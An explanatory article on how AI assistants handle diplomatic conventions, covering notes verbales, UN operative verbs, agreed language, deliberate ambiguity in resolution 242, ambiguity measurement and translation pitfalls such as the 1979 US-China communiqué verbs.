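# Training AI assistants to respect diplomatic conventions and protocol

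## What are diplomatic conventions, and where do AI assistants meet them?

Diplomatic conventions are shared expectations about how states and their envoys behave towards each other and word their communications. Some are set out in treaties, some in the handbooks of foreign ministries, and some are unwritten. Protocol is a narrower term for the rules of form, which cover rank, titles, forms of address and types of document. Since about 2023, diplomats have also worked with AI assistants, systems built on large language models that draft, translate, summarise or advise for a user and can sometimes act through other software. The same conventions apply to an official text whether a diplomat writes it alone or with an assistant's help, and a text can break one of them even if it is accurate, polite and fluent.

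In an ordinary case, one embassy sends another in the same capital a note verbale, the standard formal note between diplomatic offices. In it, the embassy announces that its government is running for a seat on a United Nations body, requests the other government's vote and offers a vote in return at a later election. A second secretary at the receiving embassy pastes the note into an AI assistant and asks for a friendly reply. The draft might well begin "Dear Ambassador", thank the embassy warmly and add that the government would be happy to support the candidature.

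Nearly all of that is wrong. A note verbale is written in the third person, from one institution to another. It opens with the embassy presenting its compliments, closes with renewed assurances of its highest consideration, and normally receives an answer in the same form. "Happy to support" promises a vote that the capital may not have decided on. It is safer to write that the embassy has taken note of the candidature and has forwarded the request to its authorities. The offer of a swap involves reciprocity, the practice of treating another state as it treats you, and a reply that ignores the offer will look like a refusal. States usually keep such vote pledges confidential, which matters as soon as the secretary pastes the note into software that a private company may run. Even the friendly tone could be a mistake if the two governments are quarrelling over something that the note does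 not mention.

Diplomats distinguish between verbs that are nearly interchangeable courtesies in everyday English. Pérez-Hernández, in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, sets out the scale as a serving diplomat uses it: "took note of" is neutral, "welcomed" implies endorsement, and "condemned" is the strongest rebuke. A writer who replaces "took note of" with "welcomed" to avoid sounding cold changes the government's position.

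### Treaty rules, written usage and unwritten expectation

The central treaty is the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which almost all states have joined. Its 53 articles regulate how the sending state (the one a diplomat represents) sets up a mission in the receiving state (the one where the diplomat serves), and what protection the mission's people, premises and papers have there. For example, the receiving state's police may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of the mission. The parties affirm in the preamble that customary law still governs matters the treaty does not settle.

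No police force enforces the Convention. A receiving state can expel a diplomat by declaring them *persona non grata*, and a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States sued Iran there after the seizure of its Tehran embassy in 1979 and won in May 1980, but the hostages went home only in January 1981, under a negotiated settlement. Governments protect embassies from day to day because they all have their own people abroad. A government that breaches the Convention therefore risks expulsions, legal claims and the same treatment of its own staff.

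Written usage, by contrast, is set out in style manuals, correspondence handbooks and orders of precedence, which each ministry or organisation can change for itself. Precedence is governed partly by treaty and partly by usage. The Convention ranks ambassadors among themselves by the date they took up their functions, but the host state decides whether an ambassador sits above or below a supreme court judge at dinner. Protocol departments and the editors at international secretariats enforce rules of usage. The penalty for a breach is usually small and, helpfully, visible, such as a returned note or a phone call that leads to an apology. It is larger when the form used expresses a political claim, as the name of a disputed territory does.

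Most of the candidature example belongs to neither group. Diplomats learn from colleagues and old files exactly how much weight "welcomed" carries, that a vote pledge is private, and that people are reluctant to touch agreed language (wording accepted in an earlier text, which nobody wants to renegotiate). Blaser (2026), who spent 34 years in the US Foreign Service, describes diplomacy in *Beyond Borders* as "a profession shaped by precedent", whose members read cables from earlier postings and study past communiqués, the public statements that parties agree at the end of a meeting. Only the counterpart enforces an unwritten expectation, and may never mention it. A delegation that feels slighted answers late, stops sharing its drafts or votes the other way.

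The consequences can still be serious. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, former diplomat Slunkin (2025) writes that even minor changes of wording at summits can provoke a political backlash or block the adoption of a text. Because the penalty comes without an explanation, the offender may never trace it to a sentence. Inadvertent breaches, which neither the assistant nor its user notices before the text reaches the other side, are most likely here. They also leave almost no record, which makes it hard to train a model on past mistakes.

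### What a language model brings to the task

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers that computes which piece of text is likely to follow a given stretch of text. It writes by doing this repeatedly. Developers set the numbers in pre-training by running the program on an enormous collection of text and adjusting them to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training on chosen examples or on ratings of the model's answers, and it turns a text predictor into something that answers requests. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the service's operator places before the user's request. It changes none of the numbers, and the operator can rewrite it in a minute.

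An assistant can learn conventions or miss them at each of these points. Public diplomatic text is plentiful, so pre-training covers treaties, resolutions and communiqués. It mostly lacks confidential notes and the instructions from capitals that explain why a text reads as it does. General fine-tuning favours the warm, direct manner that most users like, as in the "Dear Ambassador" letter. A ministry can put its own rules into the system prompt, but this covers only the rules that somebody has thought to write down.

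Pre-training data also ends at a fixed date. At the president's direction, the US State Department replaced Anthropic's Claude models with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in StateChat, its internal chatbot. According to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, this moved the end of the chatbot's training data back from June 2025 to May 2024. Without newer documents to work from, a draft written after the switch would have missed thirteen months of new ministers and changes of government, and a wrong name or title can offend.

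### Assistants in use

StateChat is the deployment with the most publicly available detail. The department launched it in 2024, and by June 2026 it had over 62,000 users and had reached 98% of US diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a page for a vendor-sponsored webcast, reports that about 55,000 people had taken generative AI training by October 2026. If both counts are right, several thousand people have used the tool without the training. The same page includes the sensible warning that familiarity does not necessarily mean confidence.

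State Department staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, so the appeal of AI assistance is easy to see. The fund, which put $18.2 million into the project, reports that users estimate they save an average of two hours a week, and that the top uses together save 20,000 hours a week. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 62,000 people saving two hours each would save 124,000. Perhaps many account holders rarely open the tool, or the average comes from its keener users. In any case, the figures measure time saved, not whether the cables got better or worse or kept to diplomatic usage.

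Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026) notes that officials may use StateChat, the State Department's chatbot, for sensitive information but not for classified material. The department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) describes testing for security, accessibility, performance, usability and safeguards, which any large employer would want. Staff use the chatbot for translation and for questions about the department's manual. In June 2025 the department told staff in a cable that StateChat would also help choose who sits on the panels that decide promotions, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job* (2025).

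Much AI use happens outside the flagship tool. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes ten teams of diplomats who each built a working training aid in a six-hour session, including chatbots for practising negotiation. Kruchoski, a former State Department official, argues in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, that the real security risk comes from staff turning to personal devices and consumer accounts when official tools fall short.

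Evidence from other institutions is thinner. Kirill Logvinov, who heads the Russian foreign ministry's department for international organisations, said that "as far as we know" the UN Secretariat uses AI to translate, write short summaries of meetings, draft and edit working papers, and search and pre-sort documents (Верпета, 2026, *Секретариат ООН уже использует нейросети в своей работе, рассказали в МИД РФ*). This is plausible, but it is one member state's description.

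Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, said on 27 November 2026 that people preparing for negotiations can ask an AI model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) reproduces the remarks with a link to the state news agency TASS. ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026) adds the caveat that negotiators must always check the output and that the human role remains crucial. Dmitriev named no agreement produced this way. It is unclear which model he had in mind, because he praised Russian ones but, as АПН points out, had recently described conversations about Russia with Grok, which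 is American.

Dmitriev's second question is the natural one to ask an assistant that works for a single principal (the person or institution it acts for). The question suits a position paper, but an agreement needs both sides to sign, and a draft that an assistant has steadily pushed towards one side may use up goodwill before the talks open.

Smaller services are often more modest and practical. Slunkin lists a British Foreign Office tool that drafts replies to routine consular emails for officers to approve or edit, a Kazakh system that writes cabinet minutes and assigns follow-up tasks, and "Victoria Shi", an AI-generated figure that has presented the Ukrainian foreign ministry's consular statements since 2024. According to Blaser, Estonia's foreign ministry uses AI to translate live and authenticate documents.

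### Four kinds of work, four kinds of risk

When an assistant drafts a text, a person normally reads it before it is sent, as the British consular officers do, but that person may stop reading closely. In The Foreign Service Journal's *At the Intersection of AI and Foreign Policy* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Atherton argues that automation makes what it automates "opaque and then invisible", and that nobody looks for mistakes in the process while the product seems to work. A reader can easily miss a misjudged "welcomed" on an otherwise flawless page.

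Many officials who would catch a bad draft cannot catch a bad translation of it, because they read only one of the two languages. Slunkin expects translation quality to keep rising fast in widely spoken languages and wants closer oversight for rarer ones, where a ministry is also least likely to have a second person who can check the text.

An assistant's advice may never reach the other side as text. It goes into a decision, and if the assistant overlooked a convention, the omission is hidden there. Kruchoski mentions an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, condense the cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, doing several days' work in one afternoon. Kruchoski also writes in The Foreign Service Journal that the tools practitioners are building "are not for high-stakes use". Strategic recommendations on a major speech look fairly high-stakes,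 so that limit may be harder to keep in practice than Kruchoski suggests.

When an AI assistant acts on its own, its errors can take effect immediately. The State Department's chief information officer wants agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks through other software. Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* gives a harmless example, an agent that tells an employee their leave balance and then files the leave slip. The employee can withdraw the slip, but an embassy that sends a mistaken note can only send another, and the first stays in the recipient's files. Pérez-Hernández recommends much more limited agents, which watch committees and prepare drafts without waiting for a request, while a diplomat still judges everything they produce.

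### Extra capacity or flattened diplomacy

Pérez-Hernández also makes the most concrete case for assistants. While a diplomat sits in one meeting, a parallel session convenes, a revised draft circulates, the capital demands an urgent analysis and a think tank publishes a report that contradicts the brief. Most of this now waits or goes unread. Pérez-Hernández argues that with well-configured agents, three diplomats can do work that used to require fifteen. That ratio is a practitioner's estimate after some months of experiments, and nobody has measured it. But the point about small delegations is strong, because the UN General Assembly has six main committees and a mission with three diplomats cannot follow them all, while a large one can. Assistants may also help missions retain knowledge. American diplomats change posts as often as every two years, and their knowledge tends to leave with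 them. Daniel Crocker, in The Foreign Service Journal, expects AI to reduce this loss.

Siddiqui (2026), drawing on more than twenty years in the US diplomatic service, argues for caution in *AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats*, published in The Foreign Service Journal. Siddiqui recalls that conversations in Britain before Brexit revealed a political mood that data alone could not have captured, and notes that no algorithm can walk into a pub and listen. Siddiqui also warns that relying on automated systems can dull diplomats' judgment and places decades of institutional memory with private firms that answer mainly to shareholders. In the same magazine, two former communications staff of the US development agency USAID go further, arguing that only a human, particularly one who grew up in the country and speaks its language, can understand what certain messages imply there. That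 is too strong as a general rule, since diplomats manage in countries where they didn't grow up, but it applies more to the unwritten expectations than to the treaty or the style manual.

Pérez-Hernández shares several of these worries. Over-reliance on AI could lead to less nuanced work, and if every delegation drafts with similar tools, their framings may converge and negotiations may lose the friction between different views. Diplomats sign the cables they send, but institutions have yet to settle who is responsible when an AI-assisted analysis proves wrong. The receiving government, meanwhile, treats a note under the embassy's seal as the sending state's position, whether a person or an AI worded it.

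Hardly anyone in this debate wants to ban AI assistants or let them work unsupervised. Siddiqui accepts assistants that speed up analysis, and both Dmitriev and Pérez-Hernández insist on human judgment. The disagreement is over whether people can still exercise that judgment when the work goes faster. If three people produce what fifteen used to, each has to vouch for five people's work, and the assistant has not made careful reading any faster. The problem is worst for small missions, which have the most to gain from an assistant but the fewest staff to notice when a draft has promised a vote.

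## Can an AI draft a communiqué without changing what it commits to?

Whether an AI edit changes what a communiqué commits to depends on a fairly small number of words, most of them verbs. This vocabulary is best documented for UN resolutions, and governments borrow much of it for their communiqués. A resolution is essentially one long sentence. According to the United Nations Editorial Manual, it opens with the name of the body, gives the background in a preamble, and ends with numbered operative paragraphs that state the body's opinions or the action it wants. Each operative paragraph begins with a verb, so a diplomat who wants to know what the members agreed to reads the verbs first.

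### A scale of verbs

The United Nations (2018) guidance for delegations lists more than thirty common operative verbs alphabetically, from "accepts" to "welcomes", without ranking them. The glosses below are approximate because governments argue over the middle of the scale.

| Wording | What the body does | Near-synonyms that change it |
|---|---|---|
| takes note of | Records that a report or statement exists | "welcomes", "appreciates" |
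| takes note with appreciation | Adds thanks, but stops short of agreeing | "takes note of", "endorses" |
| welcomes | Approves; some governments hear full endorsement | "notes", "supports" |
| endorses | Takes on the content as its own position | "welcomes", "recognizes" |
| condemns | Censures in the strongest terms | "deplores", "expresses concern" |
| decides | Takes an action, which may cost money | "recommends", "invites" |

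Adverbs and short phrases also change the strength or tone of a statement. "Strongly condemns" is harsher than "condemns", and adding "with concern" to "notes" makes it no longer neutral. Most style guides advise writers to cut such modifiers as padding, but an assistant that does so in a resolution softens a censure or removes an expression of thanks.

Governments will hold up a conference over one step on this scale. At the UN climate talks in Katowice in December 2018, vulnerable island states and other developing countries wanted the meeting to "welcome" a scientific report on limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked the word, and the US offered to "note" the report instead. A State Department spokesman said that welcoming it "would denote endorsement", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia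 against Climate Science*. The delegations could not agree on either verb that night.

The UN General Assembly officially ruled on the bottom step in decision 55/488, adopted on 7 September 2001. The decision, *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), states that both terms are neutral and "constitute neither approval nor disapproval".

UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute for diplomats, reprints a legal opinion from five months earlier on whether taking note of a report can mean agreeing to its content. The General Assembly's budget committee had asked the question, and the UN's Legal Counsel answered that it depends on the report. If the report proposes nothing that needs a decision, taking note merely acknowledges that it was presented. But if the Secretary-General proposes a specific course of action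 that needs the Assembly's decision and can be paid for within existing resources, the Assembly authorises it by taking note without further comment. The Counsel also complained that member states had recently quoted what an older opinion said about neutrality but left out what it said about authorisation.

Decision 55/488 settles whether "takes note of" signals approval, but does not address whether it authorises action. A cautious drafter should probably assume that the phrase expresses no view on a report's merits but may still let the Secretary-General go ahead with a plan in it. An assistant will miss this if it knows only the dictionary meaning of "note" or only the rule that the phrase is neutral.

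### One paragraph, improved

Suppose that a delegation gives an assistant the following invented paragraph and asks it to improve the style.

> *Takes note* of the report of the Secretary-General on water security, and requests the Secretary-General to continue to report on the matter.

The assistant returns this:

> *Welcomes* the Secretary-General's comprehensive report on water security, and requests a further, more detailed report on progress.

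The new version is livelier and repeats itself less, but it also contains three changes of position. "Welcomes" commits the delegation to approving a report whose recommendations its capital may oppose. "Comprehensive" is praise, and a country that thinks the report ignored its dispute with an upstream neighbour will object to it. The request for "a further, more detailed report" may now be a request for new work. UNITAR lists requests for a new report among the formulas that can have budget implications, which the UN's budget office then has at least 48 hours to examine. UNITAR also warns that adding "within existing resources" would not reliably avoid this.

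No published experiment seems to show how often current assistants make this swap, which probably happens because general fine-tuning leads models to favor warm wording. The closest evidence comes from contract law. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, inexpensive models write nearly 9,000 contract clauses. About 24% were ready to use. About 59% fell into the two middling-to-bad categories, often because a clause that looked professionally drafted had left out an exception or shifted a risk. For example, one clause capped a supplier's liability at the fees paid without exempting fraud.

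A panel of three language models did the scoring, people checked about a tenth of the results, and the study left out the strongest models, so its percentages don't transfer to diplomacy. Narayanan and Singh's scoring rule does transfer. They graded each clause by its worst defect instead of averaging over nine qualities, since good grammar cannot compensate for an unlawful term. A reviewer should likewise fail an AI-edited communiqué if nineteen edits are improvements but the twentieth changes "takes note of" to "welcomes".

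### Agreed language and the vice of variety

In a negotiated text, repeating a word shows that its meaning hasn't changed, so the school rule against repetition doesn't apply. A new word suggests that somebody wanted a new meaning. If paragraph 3 refers to "affected States" and paragraph 7 to "impacted countries", a careful delegate will ask whether these are two different groups and who benefits from the distinction.

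This is largely why delegations hold on to agreed language. Governments that accepted a sentence last year have already cleared it with their ministries. A new sentence needs its own clearance, even if it is better, and it gives everyone a chance to reopen neighbouring sentences they disliked but had stopped contesting. UNITAR's training slides say that previously approved text "may facilitate consideration" of a proposal. The submission rules are stricter and require anyone who bases a draft on an earlier resolution to start from the official adopted version and show every change with Track Changes. Otherwise, the UN will take longer to process the draft.

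Some substitutions create factual errors. If the Assembly "reiterates" a point, it must have made that point in a previous resolution, and United Nations editors look for the earlier text. When they can't find one, they ask the sponsor for another verb, such as "stresses". An assistant that replaces "stresses" with "reiterates" for variety may therefore refer to a precedent that doesn't exist. Similarly, a body should "recall" or "reaffirm" its own past decision, not "welcome" or "take note of" it.

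Language models are badly suited by default to preserving agreed wording. Asked to tidy a ten-page draft, a chatbot commonly writes all ten pages out again, so even sentences that nobody wanted to change may come out slightly different. UNBench, a benchmark built on Security Council records, includes a task in which models write a delegation's statement, but that is a different skill from keeping agreed text unchanged.

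One fair objection is that agreed language preserves stale phrases and makes texts unreadable to the public. Some governments do want to break with old wording, but they need to know exactly which sentence they are reopening and choose it themselves.

### Wording left open on purpose

Constructive ambiguity is wording that drafters leave open so that parties who disagree can accept the same text. A famous example is Security Council resolution 242, adopted unanimously on 22 November 1967, five months after Israel captured territory from Egypt, Jordan and Syria in the Six-Day War. The English text calls for "withdrawal of Israeli armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", with no "the" or "all" before "territories".

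The French text, quoted in *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five*, has "des territoires occupés". "Des" here contracts "de" and "les", so a French reader naturally understands "from *the* occupied territories". According to Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242*, Israel reads the English as requiring withdrawal from some of the territory, while almost all other UN members read the resolution as requiring withdrawal from all of it. Those members also rely on the preamble, which rules out acquiring territory by war.

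The drafters left out the article deliberately. The Soviet Union had tried to insert "all", and Lord Caradon, the British ambassador and principal drafter, resisted. According to Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict*, Caradon later said in an interview that the drafters could have told Israel to go back to the 1967 line. The same account notes that Israel's supporters give the English version priority because the Council voted on it.

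The argument for such wording is that without it there would probably have been no resolution at all. The wording let the Council immediately ask the Secretary-General to send a special representative to the region, even though the parties disagreed about land. Negotiators still used the text as a basis for the Madrid conference in 1991 and the Israeli-Palestinian Declaration of Principles in 1993. A precise resolution that half the parties rejected would be unlikely to have lasted as long.

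The case against the ambiguity is that it did not settle the dispute. Lynk, in *Conceived in Law*, describes a debate that was still fierce forty years later over whether the resolution requires complete withdrawal, allows minor changes to the border, or lets Israel keep some of the land permanently. Each side can quote the same sentence and accuse the other of violating it. Lynk thinks international law narrows the possible readings, but governments have not accepted that this settles the question. Ambiguity is also seldom as even-handed as it looks, because postponing a dispute benefits the party that holds the land in the meantime.

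Diplomats can reasonably disagree about whether Caradon's bargain was a good one, but an assistant asked to correct the grammar of the English sentence faces a simpler problem. "From territories occupied in the recent conflict" seems to be missing a word, and the obvious correction is to insert "the". That change would give one side the reading that the other had spent months keeping out of the English text.

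### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this kind of correction "ambiguity collapse". It occurs when a language model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one, bypassing the people who would normally debate its meaning. The paper uses "ambiguity" for both words with distinct meanings and words with imprecise limits. "From territories" is mainly the first kind, since it can mean all or some of the territories. "Appropriate measures" is the second kind, because people roughly agree on what it means but can't say exactly what it covers.

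People settle ambiguous terms all the time, and officials sometimes do it badly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating models differently. A model is cheap and always available, so any pattern in its choices recurs across a vast number of texts. Users tend to accept its polished answer as final, where they might argue with a colleague. And a decision by a court or a ministry has a named author and a procedure for appeal, which a chatbot's answer usually lacks.

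The danger that matters most for diplomacy is what they call coalition fracture. Some groups hold together only because a shared phrase lacks detail. Their main example is the protest slogan "we are the 99%", under which people angry about debt could march beside people angry about wages. They mention in passing that diplomats draft open clauses for the same purpose. Once somebody specifies what the phrase means, the members discover that they never agreed, and the coalition may break up. In a negotiation this can happen before anyone signs. If an assistant summarises "appropriate measures" as "sanctions" in a note to several delegations, a government that accepted the phrase believing it meant a letter of protest will withdraw its support.

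They trace the problem to several stages of a model's development and use. Training rewards confident answers and penalises hedging. Institutions deploy models as classifiers that must return one label. Chat windows encourage a single question and a single reply. Prompts leave details out, and the model fills them in with whatever was common in its training data. The proposed remedies address the same stages. Developers could reward a model for listing the possible readings or asking a question. An interface could show several readings side by side. One content-moderation pipeline tests each case against several paraphrases of the same rule and sends it to a person if the verdicts differ.

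The paper is conceptual, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran no experiment to measure how often models reduce an ambiguous term to one meaning. Their detailed cases come from model training, automated grading and the courts, so for diplomatic texts they offer a well-argued hypothesis. They also accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. One of their remedies, listing the possible readings, helps the official who is drafting, but putting that list in the margin of a shared draft would cause the disagreement it was meant to prevent.

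Some data support their point about scale, though the figures are now dated. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 15,919 press releases from UN country teams. Their method estimates how much of the text as a whole was written or modified by AI, not whether any single document was. The share rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 10.1% by the third quarter of that year and 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024. The starting figure may be little more than noise, because the same method estimated a share of 2–3% for corporate press releases from before ChatGPT existed.

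The series stops in September 2024, so it doesn't cover practice in late 2026. The flattening near its end is hard to interpret because adoption may have slowed or, as Liang and colleagues suggest, newer models may have become harder to detect. No foreign ministry negotiates the verbs in a press release, so the share of press releases that are AI-assisted is weak evidence about resolutions.

### Measuring whether an edit closed a question

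*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method called DELTA that might help a ministry detect ambiguity collapse in its own drafts. DELTA treats a text as ambiguous to the extent that people disagree about what it allows in concrete cases.

Each rater reads a policy and a case, then answers two yes-or-no questions. Does the policy permit this? Does the policy prohibit it? With $q = 1$ for "yes, permitted" and $q' = 1$ for "yes, prohibited", the rater's judgment is

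$$x = \frac{q + (1 - q')}{2}.$$

A clear "permitted" gives 1, a clear "prohibited" gives 0, and a rater who thinks that the policy does neither gives 0.5. For each case, the disagreement score is

$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1 - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average judgment of all raters. If everyone says "permitted", $d$ is 0. If they split down the middle, it is 1. A split of 27 to 3 gives an $\bar{x}$ of 0.9 and a score of 0.36. If every rater is undecided, the score is also 1, since a text that nobody can apply is as ambiguous as one that people apply in opposite ways. The DELTA score of a policy is the average of $d$ over all the cases.

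To test the idea on people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech, from vague ("affirms its commitment to truth") to nearly legal in precision, and used 20 real campus controversies as cases. About 300 American adults judged two policies each, so each policy had ten Republican, ten Democratic and ten independent raters. The researchers then repeated the procedure with language models as the raters, giving each a short invented identity and a paragraph on that person's values. The simulated raters' ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is a moderate correlation, and the test covered only one topic.

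Dong and colleagues' method still beat asking a model directly. When they had a model rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7, the ratings matched the human results only weakly. A second prompt, which told the model to imagine scenarios and people who might disagree, also produced a poor match. This is probably because a direct rating reflects how vague the text sounds. In another test, the researchers wrote some policies that sounded vague but that everyone applied alike, and others that sounded precise but depended on a disputed term. The direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The researchers built this test to expose that weakness, and they don't claim that their own method would survive a test designed against it. The result is still worrying for diplomats, because "from territories" also sounds precise.

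The same study found that vaguer proposals did not attract broader support across opposing camps in four online consultations, one in Taiwan on ride-hailing and three in Austria on climate policy. It also found that in a British experiment with AI-written group statements, vaguer statements mainly moved people from "strongly agree" to "slightly agree" or neutral. These results weaken the idea that ambiguity generally builds consensus. They are weaker evidence about diplomats, who accept a clause on instructions and often know exactly which reading they are agreeing to. Dong and colleagues allow that ambiguity may sometimes help elites to bargain.

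The DELTA study did not cover diplomatic texts or AI edits, but its method adapts easily. A ministry would score a paragraph before and after the assistant edits it, using the same cases and raters, because DELTA scores are comparable only within the same set-up. The raters should represent the delegations in the room. For the withdrawal clause of resolution 242, they could consider three cases, in which Israel leaves all the territory, most of it or none of it, and judge whether each outcome would satisfy the clause. If everyone accepts full withdrawal, everyone rejects none, and the raters split evenly on "most", the disagreement scores are 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33. If an assistant then inserts "all the" before "territories", everyone rejects the middle case and the average falls to 0. A drop like this is a warning that the edit has settled a question the original text left open.

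A steady score, however, proves little, because the formula gives the same result for an $\bar{x}$ of 0.1 as for 0.9 and can miss a complete reversal on which everyone agrees. If a government cited the resolution as the Assembly's approval of a report, nearly all raters would say that "takes note of" does not support this and that "endorses" does. Disagreement would be low both times, even though the commitment had changed completely. A before-and-after check therefore has to compare the average judgment on each case as well as the DELTA score. It would also be wise to have desk officers judge at least the sensitive paragraphs, since simulated raters matched real ones only loosely.

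### Working rules for an assistant

UN editors have worked with these constraints for decades, usually against a 48-hour deadline, and their rules suit an assistant quite well. They correct titles, dates and grammar without consulting anyone. They change "the summer of 2014" to "the third quarter of 2014", because summer falls at different times in the two hemispheres. They don't make changes that alter meaning, and they consult the sponsor if a language question affects substance.

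An assistant should therefore mark every change to an operative word. It should return a list of edits to the existing text, never a fresh copy, and put changes to verbs, their modifiers, numbers and articles at the top, with a note on how each affects the position. The ministry shouldn't rely on the assistant's list, though. An ordinary file-comparison program can find every altered word without AI, and since the UN publishes its lists of operative verbs, a short script can flag those that have changed. If the official does want "welcomes", the assistant should write it, because the official has then knowingly chosen to move up the scale before the other side reads the text.

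An AI assistant should leave deliberately vague wording as it is. The United Nations tells delegations that its editors can bring the six language versions into line "while preserving the desired level of vagueness", but editors cannot guess which passages are meant to be vague. Later guidance asks delegations to point out any closely negotiated wording, including punctuation, so that nobody corrects it. A ministry can do the same by locking such passages before the assistant sees the draft, or by listing them in the system prompt. Without such a list, the assistant should assume that odd phrasing in a negotiated text is deliberate.

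When the AI cannot tell whether an ambiguity is deliberate, it should ask the drafter privately before resolving it. The question should be narrow enough to answer in a word, such as "There is no article before 'territories' in the English text. Is that intended?" A drafter in a hurry will say yes to a vague request to confirm that the text is correct, and will stop reading the questions if dozens of them are about harmless phrases.

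## What is lost or added when AI translates diplomatic talks?

A delegation may negotiate all night over an English verb, but it still depends on a translator to choose the matching verb in every other language. In live talks, an interpreter has to make that choice in a few seconds. AI assistants now do both jobs, and the obvious way to judge them is by the standards diplomats already apply to human translators and interpreters.

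### What diplomats expect of an interpreter

An interpreter speaks in the first person. If a minister says "I am disappointed", the interpreter says "I am disappointed", not "the minister says that she is disappointed". This lets the two sides address each other directly and leaves the interpreter no room to comment. Interpreters who need to speak for themselves switch to the third person, as in "the interpreter did not hear the figure".

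The interpreter should also preserve what a helpful person would want to improve, including insults and hedges. "We would find that difficult" is often a diplomat's way of refusing, but the interpreter should still say "difficult" because the speaker may want to be able to agree later.

The International Association of Conference Interpreters, the main worldwide body for the profession, binds its members to strict secrecy about closed meetings. If a word has two meanings and the context doesn't settle it, good interpreters ask the speaker, which is awkward but better than guessing wrong.

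Practitioners disagree about whether interpreters should soften remarks to limit the damage they do. Defenders of softening point out that a literal version can sound harsher than the original. In November 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western ambassadors in Moscow *my vas pokhoronim*, and the interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, said "We will bury you". The translation was literal, and many Americans heard a threat of war. Khrushchev later explained that capitalism's own workers would do the burying, so a gentler translation might have been closer to what he meant. But Sukhodrev would have had to guess that on the spot, and a wrong guess would have hidden a real threat. A strict rule against softening seems right for negotiations, because speakers can take back an insult but can't correct a change they don't know about.

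### One English verb, two Chinese ones

Sometimes even a strict interpreter has no neutral word to use. A well-known case involves two communiqués between the United States and China. In the first, issued in Shanghai in February 1972 at the end of President Nixon's visit, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait "maintain there is but one China" and that Taiwan belongs to it. In the next sentence, reproduced in the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communique* (2013), the United States adds that it does not challenge this position. The second communiqué, which established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, kept "acknowledges" in the English text but used a new verb in the Chinese.

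| Passage | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, on Taiwan | acknowledges | *renshi dao* (认识到), roughly "is aware that" |
| 1979, on Taiwan | acknowledges | *chengren* (承认) |
| 1979, on the government in Beijing | recognizes | *chengren* (承认) |

*Chengren* has a wide range of meanings. *Translation and violence*, a Pearls and Irritations essay on Australia's 1972 communiqué with Beijing, lists "accepts", "admits", "agrees", "approves" and "recognises" among them. The Australian text also pairs "acknowledges" with *chengren*, following a formula that Britain had used shortly before.

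In the English text of the *Normalization Communique* (American Institute in Taiwan, 1979), the United States "recognizes" Beijing as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" its position on Taiwan, so English readers conclude that Washington conceded less on the second point. The Chinese text uses the same verb for both, and its readers can reasonably conclude that Washington conceded both points.

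Chinese officials chose their wording deliberately. Premier Zhou Enlai had pointed out the legal difference between "acknowledge" and "recognize" as early as October 1971, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024). According to later Chinese accounts, Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Wenjin chose *chengren* at the final proofreading because it suited Beijing better.

*A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (1979), a White House memo Oksenberg wrote two days after the communiqué took effect, admits that officials in Washington "never saw the Chinese translation" during the last hectic days and worked entirely from the English. State Department historians later added that Stapleton Roy, a diplomat at the US mission in Beijing, had noticed the changed verb late on 15 December, the day of the announcement. The mission didn't tell Washington. Chinese officials had said that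 the change meant nothing, several dictionaries agreed, and the announcement was about to go out.

Oksenberg prepared three replies in case of criticism: both sides had negotiated in English, using the same word as in 1972; the United States had signed nothing and had expressed its view in English; and Britain also translated *chengren* as "acknowledge". These are decent reasons why the Chinese text does not bind Washington, and later administrations have kept to the English text, but Beijing can still quote its own.

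Suppose an official who reads no Chinese asks an AI assistant to translate the Chinese text of the 1979 communiqué, which repeats one verb where the official English has "recognizes" and then "acknowledges". If the assistant writes "recognizes" both times, the translation is consistent and fits the dictionary definition, but the official will think that Washington accepted China's claim to Taiwan. Writing "acknowledges" the second time matches the official English but hides the repetition in the Chinese, while "accepts" matches neither government's English version.

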